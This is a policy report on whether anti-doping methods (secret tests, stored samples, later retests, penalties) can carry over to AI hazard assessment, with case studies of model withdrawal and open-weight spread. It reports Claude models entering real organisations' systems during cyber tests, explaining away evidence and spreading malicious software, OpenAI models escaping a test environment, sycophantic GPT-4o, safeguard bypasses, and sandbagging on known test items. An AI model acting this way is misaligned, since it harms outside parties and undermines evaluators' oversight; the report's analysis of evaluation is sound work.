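# Where the anti-doping precedent fails for AI hazard assessment

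## How anti-doping works and how it would be applied to AI models

Anti-doping is the system through which sports authorities detect and penalise athletes' use of banned drugs and methods. Since 2004 it has had a common rulebook, the World Anti-Doping Code. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) publishes the Code, and international federations, national agencies and the Olympic and Paralympic bodies apply it. Authorities keep some samples for years after an event, retest them when laboratories have better methods, and take back medals based on the results.

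Hazard assessment means testing an AI model for abilities or behaviour that could cause serious harm. A dangerous capability is an ability of this kind, such as being able to give useful help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

AI evaluators and drug testers face similar problems. The developer, meaning the organisation that trains a model and decides whether to release it, wants a clean result and may find out what the test contains. Today's test may also miss something that next year's would catch. The anti-doping precedent, as applied to AI, means keeping the tests secret, keeping a copy of the model, testing the copy again later, and penalising the developer if the later test finds what the earlier one missed. How much of this would work for AI depends on how anti-doping works in sport, which is more specific than people commonly assume.

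### The sequence in sport

WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, opens with the programme's purposes, which are to protect athletes' right to compete in doping-free sport, and so promote health, fairness and equality, and to coordinate the prevention of doping across countries and sports. WADA lists education, deterrence, detection, enforcement, compliance and the rule of law under prevention. Detection is only one of these six items, and WADA values it partly for its effect on athletes who have not yet doped.

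The rest of the anti-doping system depends on a public list of prohibited substances and methods. WADA updates the list at least once a year, and a new version normally takes effect three months after publication. A substance qualifies if WADA finds that it meets two of three criteria: it can improve performance, it endangers the athlete's health, or its use violates "the spirit of sport". Anything that can mask another banned substance also qualifies. Athletes cannot contest a listing and are responsible for knowing what is on the list.

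Athletes do not know when a tester will arrive. An anti-doping organisation may demand a sample from any athlete under its authority at any time and place. The athletes at highest priority for testing must file, for every day of the coming quarter, an overnight address and a 60-minute slot in which a tester can find them. According to WADA's *2027 International Standard for Testing*, the companion document on collecting samples, unpredictable tests deter and detect more doping. Refusing to give a sample is a violation, as are three missed tests or filing failures within twelve months.

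Athletes also do not fully know what the laboratory will look for. Laboratories work from a standard menu of analyses, but they may search for other banned substances on their own initiative, and a positive result from such a search has the same force as any other. Some laboratories also keep the existence of a method secret. The laboratory that developed a test for the designer steroid THG did not tell most of its own employees about the work until the news was public. Its director, Don Catlin, reasoned that users would otherwise have stopped taking the drug before the test was ready.

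CERA, a long-acting form of the blood-boosting hormone EPO, is an example of the method at work. The drug won European approval in 2007. According to BikeRadar's *Tour update*, its manufacturer, Roche, had been cooperating with anti-doping laboratories since 2004, so WADA had the molecule well in advance. A rumour that Roche had planted a secret marker in the drug was false. Detecting CERA at the 2008 Tour de France was still difficult, because little of it passes from blood into urine. Urine tests gave a clear positive for one rider and only faint traces for three others. Scientists then went back to blood samples taken before and during the race, and clearly found the drug in all eight samples from those four riders. A year later the head of the French anti-doping agency, Pierre Bordry, announced a test for another substance. Cycling Weekly's *New anti-doping test for Tour de France* reported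 that he would reveal neither the substance nor the method, and that the agency planned to store every sample from that year's race and test it once the method was ready.

Storage on that scale is unusual. Each anti-doping organisation must write a strategy for which samples to keep. WADA tells it to prioritise, among other things, samples from podium finishes, records and unexpected performances, and samples for which a better detection method is likely to appear. The storage period is ten years, and an organisation that discards a long-term sample early without retesting it must record why. In 2020 the International Testing Agency set up a global storage programme for the International Olympic Committee. WADA (2020) welcomed the programme and noted that a sample keeps its full legal force throughout the ten years.

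Prosecution has the same time limit. Under Article 17, which the 2027 Code retains, an authority must notify the athlete, or make a reasonable attempt to, within ten years of the alleged violation. After that, the authority cannot bring a case, even if testing has improved.

In this report, retesting means examining a stored sample again with a later or better method. The rule does not change. In its notes on permitted uses of samples, WADA describes new methods for finding substances that were already on the prohibited list when the athlete gave the sample. If a retest finds one, its presence is enough for a violation. Under this standard, called strict liability, the authority does not have to prove intent or knowledge, though the athlete's degree of fault affects the length of the ban.

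An athlete in an individual sport who fails a test taken at a competition loses the result, along with any medal, points and prize. The athlete usually also loses later results, up to the start of a suspension or ban, and prize money that an authority recovers should go to the athletes who would have won it. The starting point for a ban is four years for the substances least likely to have an innocent explanation and two years for most others. A ban applies in every sport whose governing bodies have signed the Code. Authorities can backdate a ban to make up for procedural delays, but the years between the first analysis of a sample and its retest do not count as such a delay.

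Because stored samples can be re-analysed, athletes have reason to worry about what future laboratories could detect. The Analytical Scientist, a magazine for laboratory chemists, presents storage and later re-analysis as a deterrent for this reason. This argument about incentives is plausible, but it does not measure how many athletes the practice has deterred.

### The AI version, step by step

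Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal to model AI hazard assessment on anti-doping. Any version of the scheme therefore has to be reconstructed from parts that researchers have defended separately and for other reasons. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, proposing secret questions, supervised testing and disqualification for leaks. But its scheme is based on human exams such as the SAT and the bar exam, and it is meant to punish cheating, so it would not penalize a dangerous model that took the test without cheating.

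If anti-doping methods were applied to AI models, an evaluator would write a test set of tasks that reveal a dangerous capability before or around a model's release, and show it to nobody outside. At release, the developer would deposit a copy of the model in an archive. Months or years later, the evaluator would test the archived copy again, with new tasks or better elicitation (the prompting, tools and further training that bring out what a model can do). If these tests showed that the model had the capability at release, an authority would penalise the developer.

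A model consists mainly of its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, but users interact with the weights combined with a procedure for generating answers and a set of safeguards. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, point out that a developer could show evaluators one version and sell another, and that evaluators often need a version without safeguards to see the most a model can do. An archive meant to serve as evidence would therefore have to hold the weights, the procedure and the safeguards, with an identifier linking the deposited copy to the one on sale. Such a copy would be better evidence than a urine sample in one way, because it does not degrade and testing does not use it up.

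Custody is less promising. WADA may take physical possession of any sample held by a laboratory, with or without notice. Model weights are a developer's most valuable secret, and a thief who copied an archive of them would have the product. An athlete who walks away from a tester commits a violation, but when Bucknall and colleagues wrote, outside evaluations of AI models rested on voluntary agreements, and a developer that disliked the terms could walk away without penalty.

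Where the model runs also matters. A hosted model runs on computers its developer controls or contracts for, so the developer can change or end access to it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters for download, so anyone can copy, run and modify them.

### Secret tests and the Volkswagen comparison

The case for secret test sets starts from a basic rule of machine learning, which is that a system should never be tested on the data it trained on. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) explains that a flexible enough system can memorise the answers, and will then score perfectly and fail on anything new. Public test questions end up in training data even when no one intends it. Wohnig and colleagues cite audits that found over 45% overlap on question-answering benchmarks, and a result in which GPT-4, an older model, could fill in hidden answer options from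 a well-known test 57% of the time, well above chance.

Each reported score reveals a little about a hidden test, so participants who keep learning whether they did better than last time can tune a system to questions they have never seen. Organisers of public competitions therefore often keep two private test sets, one for the running league table and one for the final result. Gal, who has helped to run such competitions, including one on finding brain tumours in scans, advises assuming that every evaluation is adversarial.

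In hazard assessment, unlike in a competition, the developer usually wants a low score. If it knew the questions, it could train the model to refuse those tasks or do them badly without removing the underlying ability. The evaluator would then mistake the low score for a lack of dangerous ability.

Volkswagen did something similar with cars. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that software in certain models detected emissions tests from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The cars ran clean during the test but, by Gal's account, emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the US limit on the road. Bucknall and colleagues also draw this comparison and add a point about secrecy, that Volkswagen could hardly have written software that tracked the official procedure's parameters so precisely without knowing them in detail.

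The comparison with Volkswagen is imperfect because an AI developer could cheat more easily. Volkswagen needed software that could detect a test because customers had its cars and the company could not know when one might be tested. An AI developer usually knows about every test and controls the system throughout, so it can simply behave differently while the test is under way.

The problem is worse for a hosted model, because the evaluator has to send the secret questions to the developer's own computers, as if an anti-doping laboratory had to test samples on the athlete's premises. Some developers offer not to retain the data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify this. The organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set, holding back the fully private one as a precaution. Open weights remove this problem, because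 an evaluator can download the model and test it unobserved, but no authority can recall such a model after its release.

Archiving a model reduces the need to keep test questions secret. A copy frozen in 2026 cannot have trained on questions written in 2028, just as a stored blood sample cannot adapt to a new assay. Secrecy therefore hardly matters when retesting that copy, as long as the evaluator, not the developer, runs the retest and the copy's identity is certain. It still matters for the first test and for every later model tested with the same questions. Because questions lose their value through use, Wohnig and colleagues propose retiring a fraction of them each round and never reusing them for scores once they are public.

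There are also reasonable arguments for openness. Wohnig and colleagues complain that a private test gives its keeper sole control over what counts as a pass. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the questions are any good. Another argument is that developers know their models best. After the evaluation group now called METR audited an Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept both the concern about control and the value of developers' knowledge. They would address the first by accrediting evaluators and limiting strict secrecy to sensitive subjects, and the second by giving evaluators deeper access, even if evaluators must rediscover some things the developer already knows.

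Another approach, used in sport, is to publish the rule and keep only the test method secret. Athletes know that EPO is banned but do not need to know every assay the laboratory uses. If the first portion of a sample tests positive, they can have a second portion analysed. An AI authority could likewise publish the capabilities and thresholds that count, keep the test tasks secret, and allow appeals. This part of the precedent seems sound to the extent that someone can list those capabilities and thresholds.

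### What corresponds to what

| In sport | Nearest counterpart in AI | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete | The developer, which can pay a penalty, or the model, which takes the test | **No clear counterpart**: the role splits in two |
| Banned substance | Dangerous capability | Partly: a capability can emerge in training without anyone adding it |
| Sample | Archived copy of the model | Well, if the copy matches the released version |
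| Competition | Release and use | **No clear counterpart**: use has no finishing line |
| Medal | Revenue, users, a place in the rankings | **No clear counterpart**: mostly nobody's to take back |
| Ban | Withdrawal of the model, or a bar on the developer's releases | Partly: an authority can end access to a hosted model only |

The athlete is the hardest row of the table to translate to AI. In an ordinary doping case, the same person takes the substance, gives the sample, wins the medal and serves the ban, and this is a large part of why the system is fair. In AI, the sample comes from the model and the ban falls on the developer. If the developer is treated as the athlete, the penalty may leave a dangerous model in use. If the model is treated as the athlete, its developer can retire it and release a successor with a clean record the next month.

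Horse doping is a closer parallel. WADA leaves doping rules for animals to the federations of the sports that use them, and in equestrian events the horse provides the sample while a person answers the charge. Applied to AI, the developer is the responsible rider and the model is the horse. This is probably the best reading of the row, and it settles whom to penalise but not what to do about the model.

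A medal is an unusual gain because the sports body that awards it can also cancel it and give it to the runner-up, an identifiable person who was wronged. A developer that releases a model gains customers, income and investment, none of which a testing authority conferred. The closest equivalent to a medal is a position on a benchmark's league table, which the organiser can remove. But few developers would regard that position as the main prize, and giving it to the runner-up would not compensate the people harmed by a dangerous capability.

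Filling in a table like this is easy and proves little. Volkswagen's cars looked like a good match for AI models until Bucknall and colleagues asked who controlled access. Each part of the scheme carries over only if the conditions that make it work are also present in the new case. For example, taking back a medal after eight years works because the medal still exists, the authority that awarded it can cancel it, and the rightful winner can still receive it.

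## Harm done before the finding

Sports results are relative. If a runner comes third and officials disqualify one of the two who finished ahead, the runner moves up to second. Officials can make this correction the next day or ten years later without rerunning the race, as long as they still have the list of results.

Retests of stored samples accounted for 57% of the 134 doping violations that affected medals at the Summer Games between 1968 and 2012, according to a count cited in *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* (Westmattelmann, Sprenger et al., 2025).

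### The 2004 Olympic shot put

The men's shot put final at the Athens Olympics was held in August 2004 in the ancient stadium at Olympia. The American Adam Nelson threw 21.16 metres on his first attempt and, as he told the U.S. Congress in 2017, led for 58 of the competition's 60 throws. Yuriy Bilonog of Ukraine matched that distance with the 59th. A tie in the shot put goes to the athlete with the better second-best throw. Sports Illustrated's *Nelson on cusp of Olympic gold* (2012) reports that Nelson had no second-best throw because he had fouled on every attempt since the first. The last throw of the day was his and would have won, but he fouled again, and Bilonog took the gold medal.

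The International Olympic Committee (IOC) had kept samples from Athens, and in 2012 laboratories re-analysed some of them with methods that were not available in 2004 (IOC, 2012). In July 2012 the IOC reported that Bilonog's sample contained oxandrolone, a banned steroid. He offered no defence. On 5 December the IOC disqualified him, withdrew his medal and asked the IAAF, athletics' world federation, to change the results. AP (2013) reported on 30 May 2013 that Nelson was officially the champion. According to LetsRun's *“The Scarlet Letter Law” & The “Fair Play Fund”* (2016), Nelson received the medal that July in the food court of Atlanta's airport.

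Detection lag is the time between the start of a violation or hazard and its discovery. The lag in this case was almost eight years, counted from the final, and the procedure then took most of another year.

Nelson got back the title, the medal and his place in the results. The IAAF also announced a substitute ceremony at the US Championships, with a laurel wreath, the national anthem and a victory lap. By then he had retired. He told KRCU Public Radio (2013) that it was "a little bit cruel" to lose the original ceremony in that setting.

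Nelson did not get back the money he lost, which he put at $2.5 million in sponsorship and appearance fees over five years in Axios' *Doping cheats athletes of glory — and big paydays* (2017). The figure is his own, and it assumes a career he never had. He told Sports Illustrated that the defeat in Athens had made him work harder, so he might not have won the world title a year later if he had been Olympic champion. Still, he clearly lost some income. His agent had told him after an earlier silver medal that a gold would have been worth at least $500,000, and after his shoe and clothing contract ran out at the end of 2004, he had no sponsor for two years. A sports agent told Axios that top athletes in the sport usually make most of their money in the first few years after a medal, and those years have passed if the doping is detected late. As for restitution, the IAAF had struggled even to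 make some dopers return their prize money.

Another American, John Godina, was ninth after three rounds, and only the top eight get three more throws. Without Bilonog he would have been eighth. The IOC and the IAAF could move athletes up the rankings afterwards, but they could not give Godina the throws he had missed.

Correcting the results also requires that the next athlete in line be honest. When the sprinter Marion Jones lost her 100-metre title from the 2000 Olympics, nobody else received it. Sports Illustrated supposed that this was because the silver and bronze medallists had doping histories too. Weightlifting had the same problem on a larger scale. Kolliari-Turner, Oliver and colleagues (2021) report in *Doping practices in international weightlifting* that retests of samples from the 2008 and 2012 Games exposed 61 lifters, 34 of them medallists.

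### Harm to people outside the competition

Even this partial repair depends on the victim and the offender having competed for the same thing. In most of the harm that hazard assessment is meant to prevent, they did not. Suppose criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital's network. The patients were not competing with the model's developer, so disqualifying the developer would not move them up any ranking. An authority can fine the developer or bar its next release, but neither penalty repairs the harm to the patients.

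One exception is a rival developer that held back its own model for more testing and lost customers to a faster, less careful company. Its position is similar to Nelson's, and a late finding might win some of those customers back. But harm to rivals is a small part of the harm a dangerous capability can do.

Time also works differently. Bilonog took one gold medal in one final, and the delay made that loss worse for the same few people. A model in daily use can harm new people for as long as the problem goes unnoticed. A simple formula gives the size of the effect:

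**harm before discovery = users × harm rate per user-day × detection lag**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has 10 million daily users and causes one serious incident per 100 million user-days, where a user-day is one person using the system for one day. The model then causes an average of 0.1 incidents a day. If the problem stays hidden for 240 days, the expected total is 24 incidents. If someone finds it after a week, the expected total is 0.7, and there is about an even chance that no incident will have happened.

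The formula assumes that the number of users and the harm rate stay constant. If the user base grew steadily from zero to 10 million over the 240 days, the expected total would be 12. The formula also counts every incident equally, which is a serious flaw if one could be a thousand times worse than the rest. It also leaves out harm that continues after the developer withdraws the model.

The lag partly depends on the other two quantities. If nobody retests the model, the developer learns of the problem only when someone notices an incident and traces it to the model. Suppose this happens with one incident in 24. On average, there will then be 24 incidents up to and including the one that reveals the problem. More users would bring the discovery forward without changing this average. To reduce the number of victims, someone has to find the problem without waiting for victims to report it.

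The record looks cleaner than it is until testing detects past violations. As of 2013, the recorded positive tests numbered 23 for Athens 2004, 14 for Beijing 2008 and 11 for London 2012, according to Wassong (2026) in *Institutionelle Entwicklungslinien der Anti-Doping-Politik des Internationalen Olympischen Komitees*, a history of the IOC's anti-doping policy. The fall looked like evidence that the IOC was containing the problem. Laboratories then retested around 1,100 samples from Beijing and London. By 2017 they had caught about 100 more athletes, according to *Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime*, an article about German cyclists and track and field athletes. Similarly, an AI developer with no known incidents may have had incidents that no one has detected yet.

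Better tests shorten the lag, but only up to a point. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model an evaluator who wants to know when AI systems cross a danger threshold. They place danger on a single scale and assume that each test looks for a particular level of it. Only tests aimed between the threshold and the system's true level can reveal the crossing, because tests aimed above the true level always come back negative and tests aimed below the threshold cannot show that the system has crossed it.

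In the simplest version, where tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of detection is 1 − e^(−kd), where k is the sensitivity of the tests and d is how far the model has gone past the threshold. The chance is zero at the threshold and reaches one half when d is about 0.69/k, so doubling the sensitivity halves how far a model can go before detection is more likely than not.

The formula also shows why retesting an archived model can work. The copy does not change, so d is fixed, but k rises as evaluators learn to write better tests. If kd is 0.2 at release, the evaluator has an 18% chance of spotting the danger. If tests later become five times as sensitive, the chance is 63%. However, Bova and colleagues do not model harm, and the released version stays in use for the years that k is rising.

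### Anthropic's search of its stored transcripts

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a search that is the closest any AI developer has come to a doping retest. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began searching the stored transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, which show what a model wrote and did during each run.

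Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, among 141,006 runs, in which a Claude model entered the real systems of an outside organisation. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets, but the test environment was misconfigured. The earliest incidents dated from April. In the most serious one, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of an organisation's data. In another, 15 outside systems ran malicious software that a model had published. Anthropic made contact with two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

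In August, while assembling transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found a set that the July search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The incident had gone undetected for about seven months, close to the 240 days in the invented example.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring about the scale of the problem, although Anthropic ran the search on its own models and used one of them as the reviewer.

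Without the transcripts, Anthropic could hardly have reconstructed what had happened in January, and the affected organisations might never have known that they had something to repair. The transcripts also allowed Anthropic to reexamine the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. For its September assessment, it restarted models partway through the recorded runs and altered the evidence in front of them. In the most worrying incident, clearer evidence that the targets were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had tended to explain away inconvenient evidence and had been reckless in pursuing their task. The experiment required both the old transcripts and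 the old models, which is probably the best practical argument for an archive.

The models had entered other people's systems before anyone read the transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave it no warning of misconduct this severe. The intrusions happened during safety tests of a kind that the company regularly runs before release, so some of the harm did not depend on a product being on the market. Anthropic believes that blocking the test machines' internet access would have prevented all four incidents, which no later search could have done.

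The search also differed from a doping retest because no authority could order it and Anthropic itself held the evidence. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to look, and without that disclosure the lag might have been much longer.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible harm

How much a detection lag matters depends on what someone can still do for the victim when it ends. A harm is reversible if someone can restore what was there before, compensable if nobody can restore it but money can make up for the loss, and irreversible if neither is possible.

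| Kind of harm | In the 2004 shot put | From an AI model | What can follow a late finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Nelson's title and place in the results | Deleted records, if a good backup exists; stolen passwords nobody has used yet | Restoration |
| Compensable | Nelson's lost income | Fraud losses, lost trade, the cost of cleaning up after an intrusion | Payment, if the victim can prove the cause and the developer can pay |
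| Irreversible | The ceremony at Olympia; Godina's three throws | Deaths; private data that has spread; a released pathogen | Punishment, and care for the survivors |

Harm can move down this table before anyone discovers it. A company that learns of a stolen password the same afternoon can change it and lose almost nothing. If it learns seven months later, someone may have used the password to copy customer records, and the company will have to pay investigators and lawyers. Once the records are circulating, the company can't make them private again, however much it spends.

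Harms in the middle row can be compensated only if the victim knows about the harm, someone can show that the model caused the loss, and the developer has enough money. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's July report did not know about the harm. Causation is harder to show when a criminal used the model as one tool among several. A company could pay for a few intrusions out of ordinary revenue, but not for an epidemic. Even for intrusions, it is unsettled who owes what. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* described the July cases as the latest to raise questions about liability.

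Many cyberattacks cause harm that can mostly be reversed or compensated, provided that someone finds them early and they do not hit a hospital or a power grid. But if a model's help with a biological weapon leads to an attack, almost all of the harm that matters is irreversible, and a retest that later finds the model's capability is useful mainly for preventing another attack.

### Deterrence instead of repair

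A defender of the precedent can reply that samples are stored mainly to deter doping, and that if athletes are deterred, there is no harm to repair.

Evidence from sport gives this reply some support. Westmattelmann and colleagues simulated athletes who compete for prize money and decide whether to dope. In the simulation, a first test catches a doped athlete 20% of the time, and retests become more accurate the longer a sample has been stored. Doping fell as authorities stored samples for longer and retested more of them, though each further increase helped less. The greater certainty of punishment outweighed the delay. But the researchers assumed that testing would improve, and they warn against treating their results as empirical evidence.

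Real athletes seem less convinced by retesting. Westmattelmann and colleagues also cite a survey in which 146 elite athletes rated stored samples as only moderately effective, and *Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime* cites research in which athletes judged later retesting to be half as strong a deterrent as prompt detection. A weaker deterrent is still useful, and a developer might well respond to the threat of a large penalty if it knows enough about its model to do so.

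In the formula, however, deterrence lowers the harm rate but does not change the lag. In the invented example, if the threat of a penalty made the developer careful enough to halve the rate of incidents, 12 incidents would still occur over 240 days. Finding the problem within a week, with no deterrence, would leave 0.7. The penalty would have to prevent 97% of incidents to match that. Deterrence in sport does not have to work nearly as well, because officials can still reassign the medal when it fails.

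The threat of a penalty could also shorten the lag by giving developers a reason to search their own records before anyone else does. But it could lengthen the lag instead. Anthropic found its four incidents because it had kept hundreds of millions of transcripts and chose to read them, and it then published what it found. If an authority punished developers based on such records, they could protect themselves most easily by keeping fewer of them. An athlete can't do this, because someone else stores the sample.

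## Withdrawing a model after release

In sport, even a late doping finding can keep an athlete out of the next competition, because organisers decide who may enter. A banned athlete can still run just as fast elsewhere, but without winning prizes or cheating other competitors. Sports bodies therefore don't need to undo a drug's effects, as long as they can keep the athlete out of events they control.

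Unlike an athlete, who needs an event to compete in, an AI model can be used wherever someone can run it. A model that can help a criminal break into a network can do so on a private computer as well as through a public website, so a ban works only if it stops people from running the model. Whether anyone can do that depends on who holds the copies.

### Changing or ending access to a hosted model

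People who use a hosted model send it questions and get back answers but never have the weights, so the developer can still intervene. It can change the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), filter questions before they reach the model, send questions to an older version, close accounts, or switch the model off.

OpenAI used two of these controls in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the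 problem, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The detection lag was therefore about three days, and the faulty version was withdrawn roughly five days after it first reached users. In the Athens shot put, the detection lag alone was almost eight years.

Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later found the sycophancy by watching the model in use, not by retesting a stored copy. It could fix the problem quickly because it still had the old version and controlled every computer that ran the new one.

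An outside authority can use the same control by ordering the developer to suspend access. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that on 12 June the company received an export-control order covering all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for every customer. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable returned on 1 July. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI also received a request to limit a new model, GPT-5.6,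 to vetted partners.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) counters that every other model the company tried, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. If it is right, the suspension took very little away from attackers, while legitimate users lost Fable for 19 days.

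The government could undo its decision. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests, and then switched the model back on. Because withdrawing a hosted model is reversible, an authority can reasonably order it before it is sure, much as sports bodies can suspend an athlete before a hearing.

### What remains after a hosted model is gone

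Switching off a hosted model prevents new answers but does not undo the effects of earlier ones. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o, but it could not take back five days of bad advice or undo what people had done because of it. In one of the incidents that Anthropic found in its stored transcripts, 15 outside systems ran malicious software that a Claude model had published. Shutting down the model that afternoon would not have removed the software.

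A developer also cannot withdraw stolen weights, because a thief who has copied them can run the model without the developer's computers. Few people may have access at first, but a thief has good reason to keep quiet, and the developer may not know there is a copy to look for.

Some of a withdrawn model's abilities can also persist in other models. In distillation, a developer collects one model's answers and trains another model on them. American officials and companies have accused Chinese developers of doing this to American models without permission. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that the resulting models do not match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026) replied a day later, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity abilities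 of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. It is hard for an outsider to establish how much of any one ability came from distillation. But if distillation did pass a dangerous capability to a second model, withdrawing the first would not remove it from the second.

Despite these gaps, withdrawing a hosted model still achieves most of what a sporting ban does. For a model with open weights, it is hard to say what a ban would consist of.

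### How copies of open weights spread

A developer publishes a model's weights by uploading large files to a download site, often Hugging Face. Anyone who downloads them gets a complete working model that never has to contact the developer. The site can count the downloads but not the copies made from them, since a company that downloads the files once can install them on a thousand machines.

Some people then upload the files again, under their own accounts or on other sites. A site that wants to remove exact copies can find them by their digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file's contents.

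Identifying copies by their file fingerprint stops working once someone compresses the model, usually by storing each parameter less precisely. The compressed version is for practical purposes the same model, but its fingerprint is completely different. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters, which would take up about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each and about 380 gigabytes at half a byte each. The smaller version may perform a little worse, but it runs on cheaper hardware, so more people can use it.

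Other people fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) and publish the result under a new name. Many of these derivatives are harmless, such as a version that is better at medical Portuguese, but others are not. The OpenAI study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that third parties have published "uncensored" versions of many open models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B Uncensored. Meta published Llama, DeepSeek trained a version of it on answers from its own R1 model, and somebody else altered the result. If Meta deleted Llama from its website, the other two models would work as before.

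A developer that regrets a release can delete its own files and ask hosting sites to delete re-uploaded copies. This may be worth doing because it makes the model harder to find, but it does not delete the copies people have already downloaded.

Changing the licence achieves even less. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, modify and redistribute the files. If Z.ai attached a stricter licence to later downloads, earlier recipients would normally keep the permission they had. Even if they lost it, Z.ai would have to find them and take them to court. A company with a legal department might comply, but someone planning to extort a hospital is unlikely to.

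### WizardLM-2

In April 2024, Microsoft tried to withdraw WizardLM-2, an open language model, within hours of its release. Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing had published the model. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that Microsoft presented it as one of the most powerful open models to date.

Microsoft's rules required approval from its Deployment Safety Board before any model was published. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), which summarises a report by The Information, cites an employee who said the board tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks such as creating violent or disturbing content. The WizardLM-2 team had not put its model through this test. The researchers announced that they had "accidentally missed" the step. Microsoft took the model down, and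 the researchers deleted the blog post that described it.

By then, several people had downloaded the files. They uploaded them again to Hugging Face and to the code-sharing site GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The consultancy Memetica noticed this first. 404 Media concluded that nobody could effectively remove the model from the internet. Microsoft declined to comment.

Neither account suggests that WizardLM-2 was dangerous. Microsoft had missed a test, not failed one, and the test was for offensive content rather than help with weapons. But the conditions for withdrawing the model were about as favourable as one could hope for. Microsoft discovered the problem itself, acted the same day and owned one of the sites where the copies turned up. If withdrawal failed under these conditions, it is unlikely to succeed two years after release, when a retest has found a problem and thousands of companies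 have built products on the model.

### Harm that continues after a takedown

The earlier formula for harm stopped at the discovery, as if all use ended then. For open weights it needs another term, in which *r* is the share of use that continues after the takedown:

**total harm = users × harm rate per user-day × (detection lag + *r* × days since takedown)**

When a developer switches off a hosted model, *r* is zero, leaving aside stolen copies. If *r* is one fifth for an open model, and the other invented numbers are the same as before (10 million daily users and 0.1 incidents a day), the rate after the takedown falls to 0.02 incidents a day, or about seven a year, with no end date. If the developer took 240 days to discover the problem, 24 incidents would already have happened, and continued use would cause another 24 in a little over three years.

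Early discovery therefore helps less than it does for a hosted model. Finding the problem within a week kept the expected total to 0.7 incidents. If a fifth of the use continued, the copies would add another 0.7 in 35 days.

A constant *r* is probably too pessimistic, because people give up old models for better ones. If the remaining use halved every year, the expected harm after the takedown would total about 10.5 incidents instead of growing forever. But it is probably too optimistic to treat the remaining users as average users. Ordinary customers are the most likely to switch when a developer announces a problem, while people who want the dangerous capability have a reason to stay. If those people caused all the incidents and none of them left, use could fall by four fifths while incidents continued at 0.1 a day.

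### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If nobody can reverse a release, any useful test has to come before it. OpenAI acted on this reasoning before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Other developers had estimated the risk of open models by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues saw a basic flaw in testing only the published version, because a determined attacker would use a modified one, so they built a modified version themselves.

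OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, plenty of data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on an existing one. The researchers then used OpenAI's best methods to make versions of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, that almost never refused and were as capable as possible in either biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release these versions.

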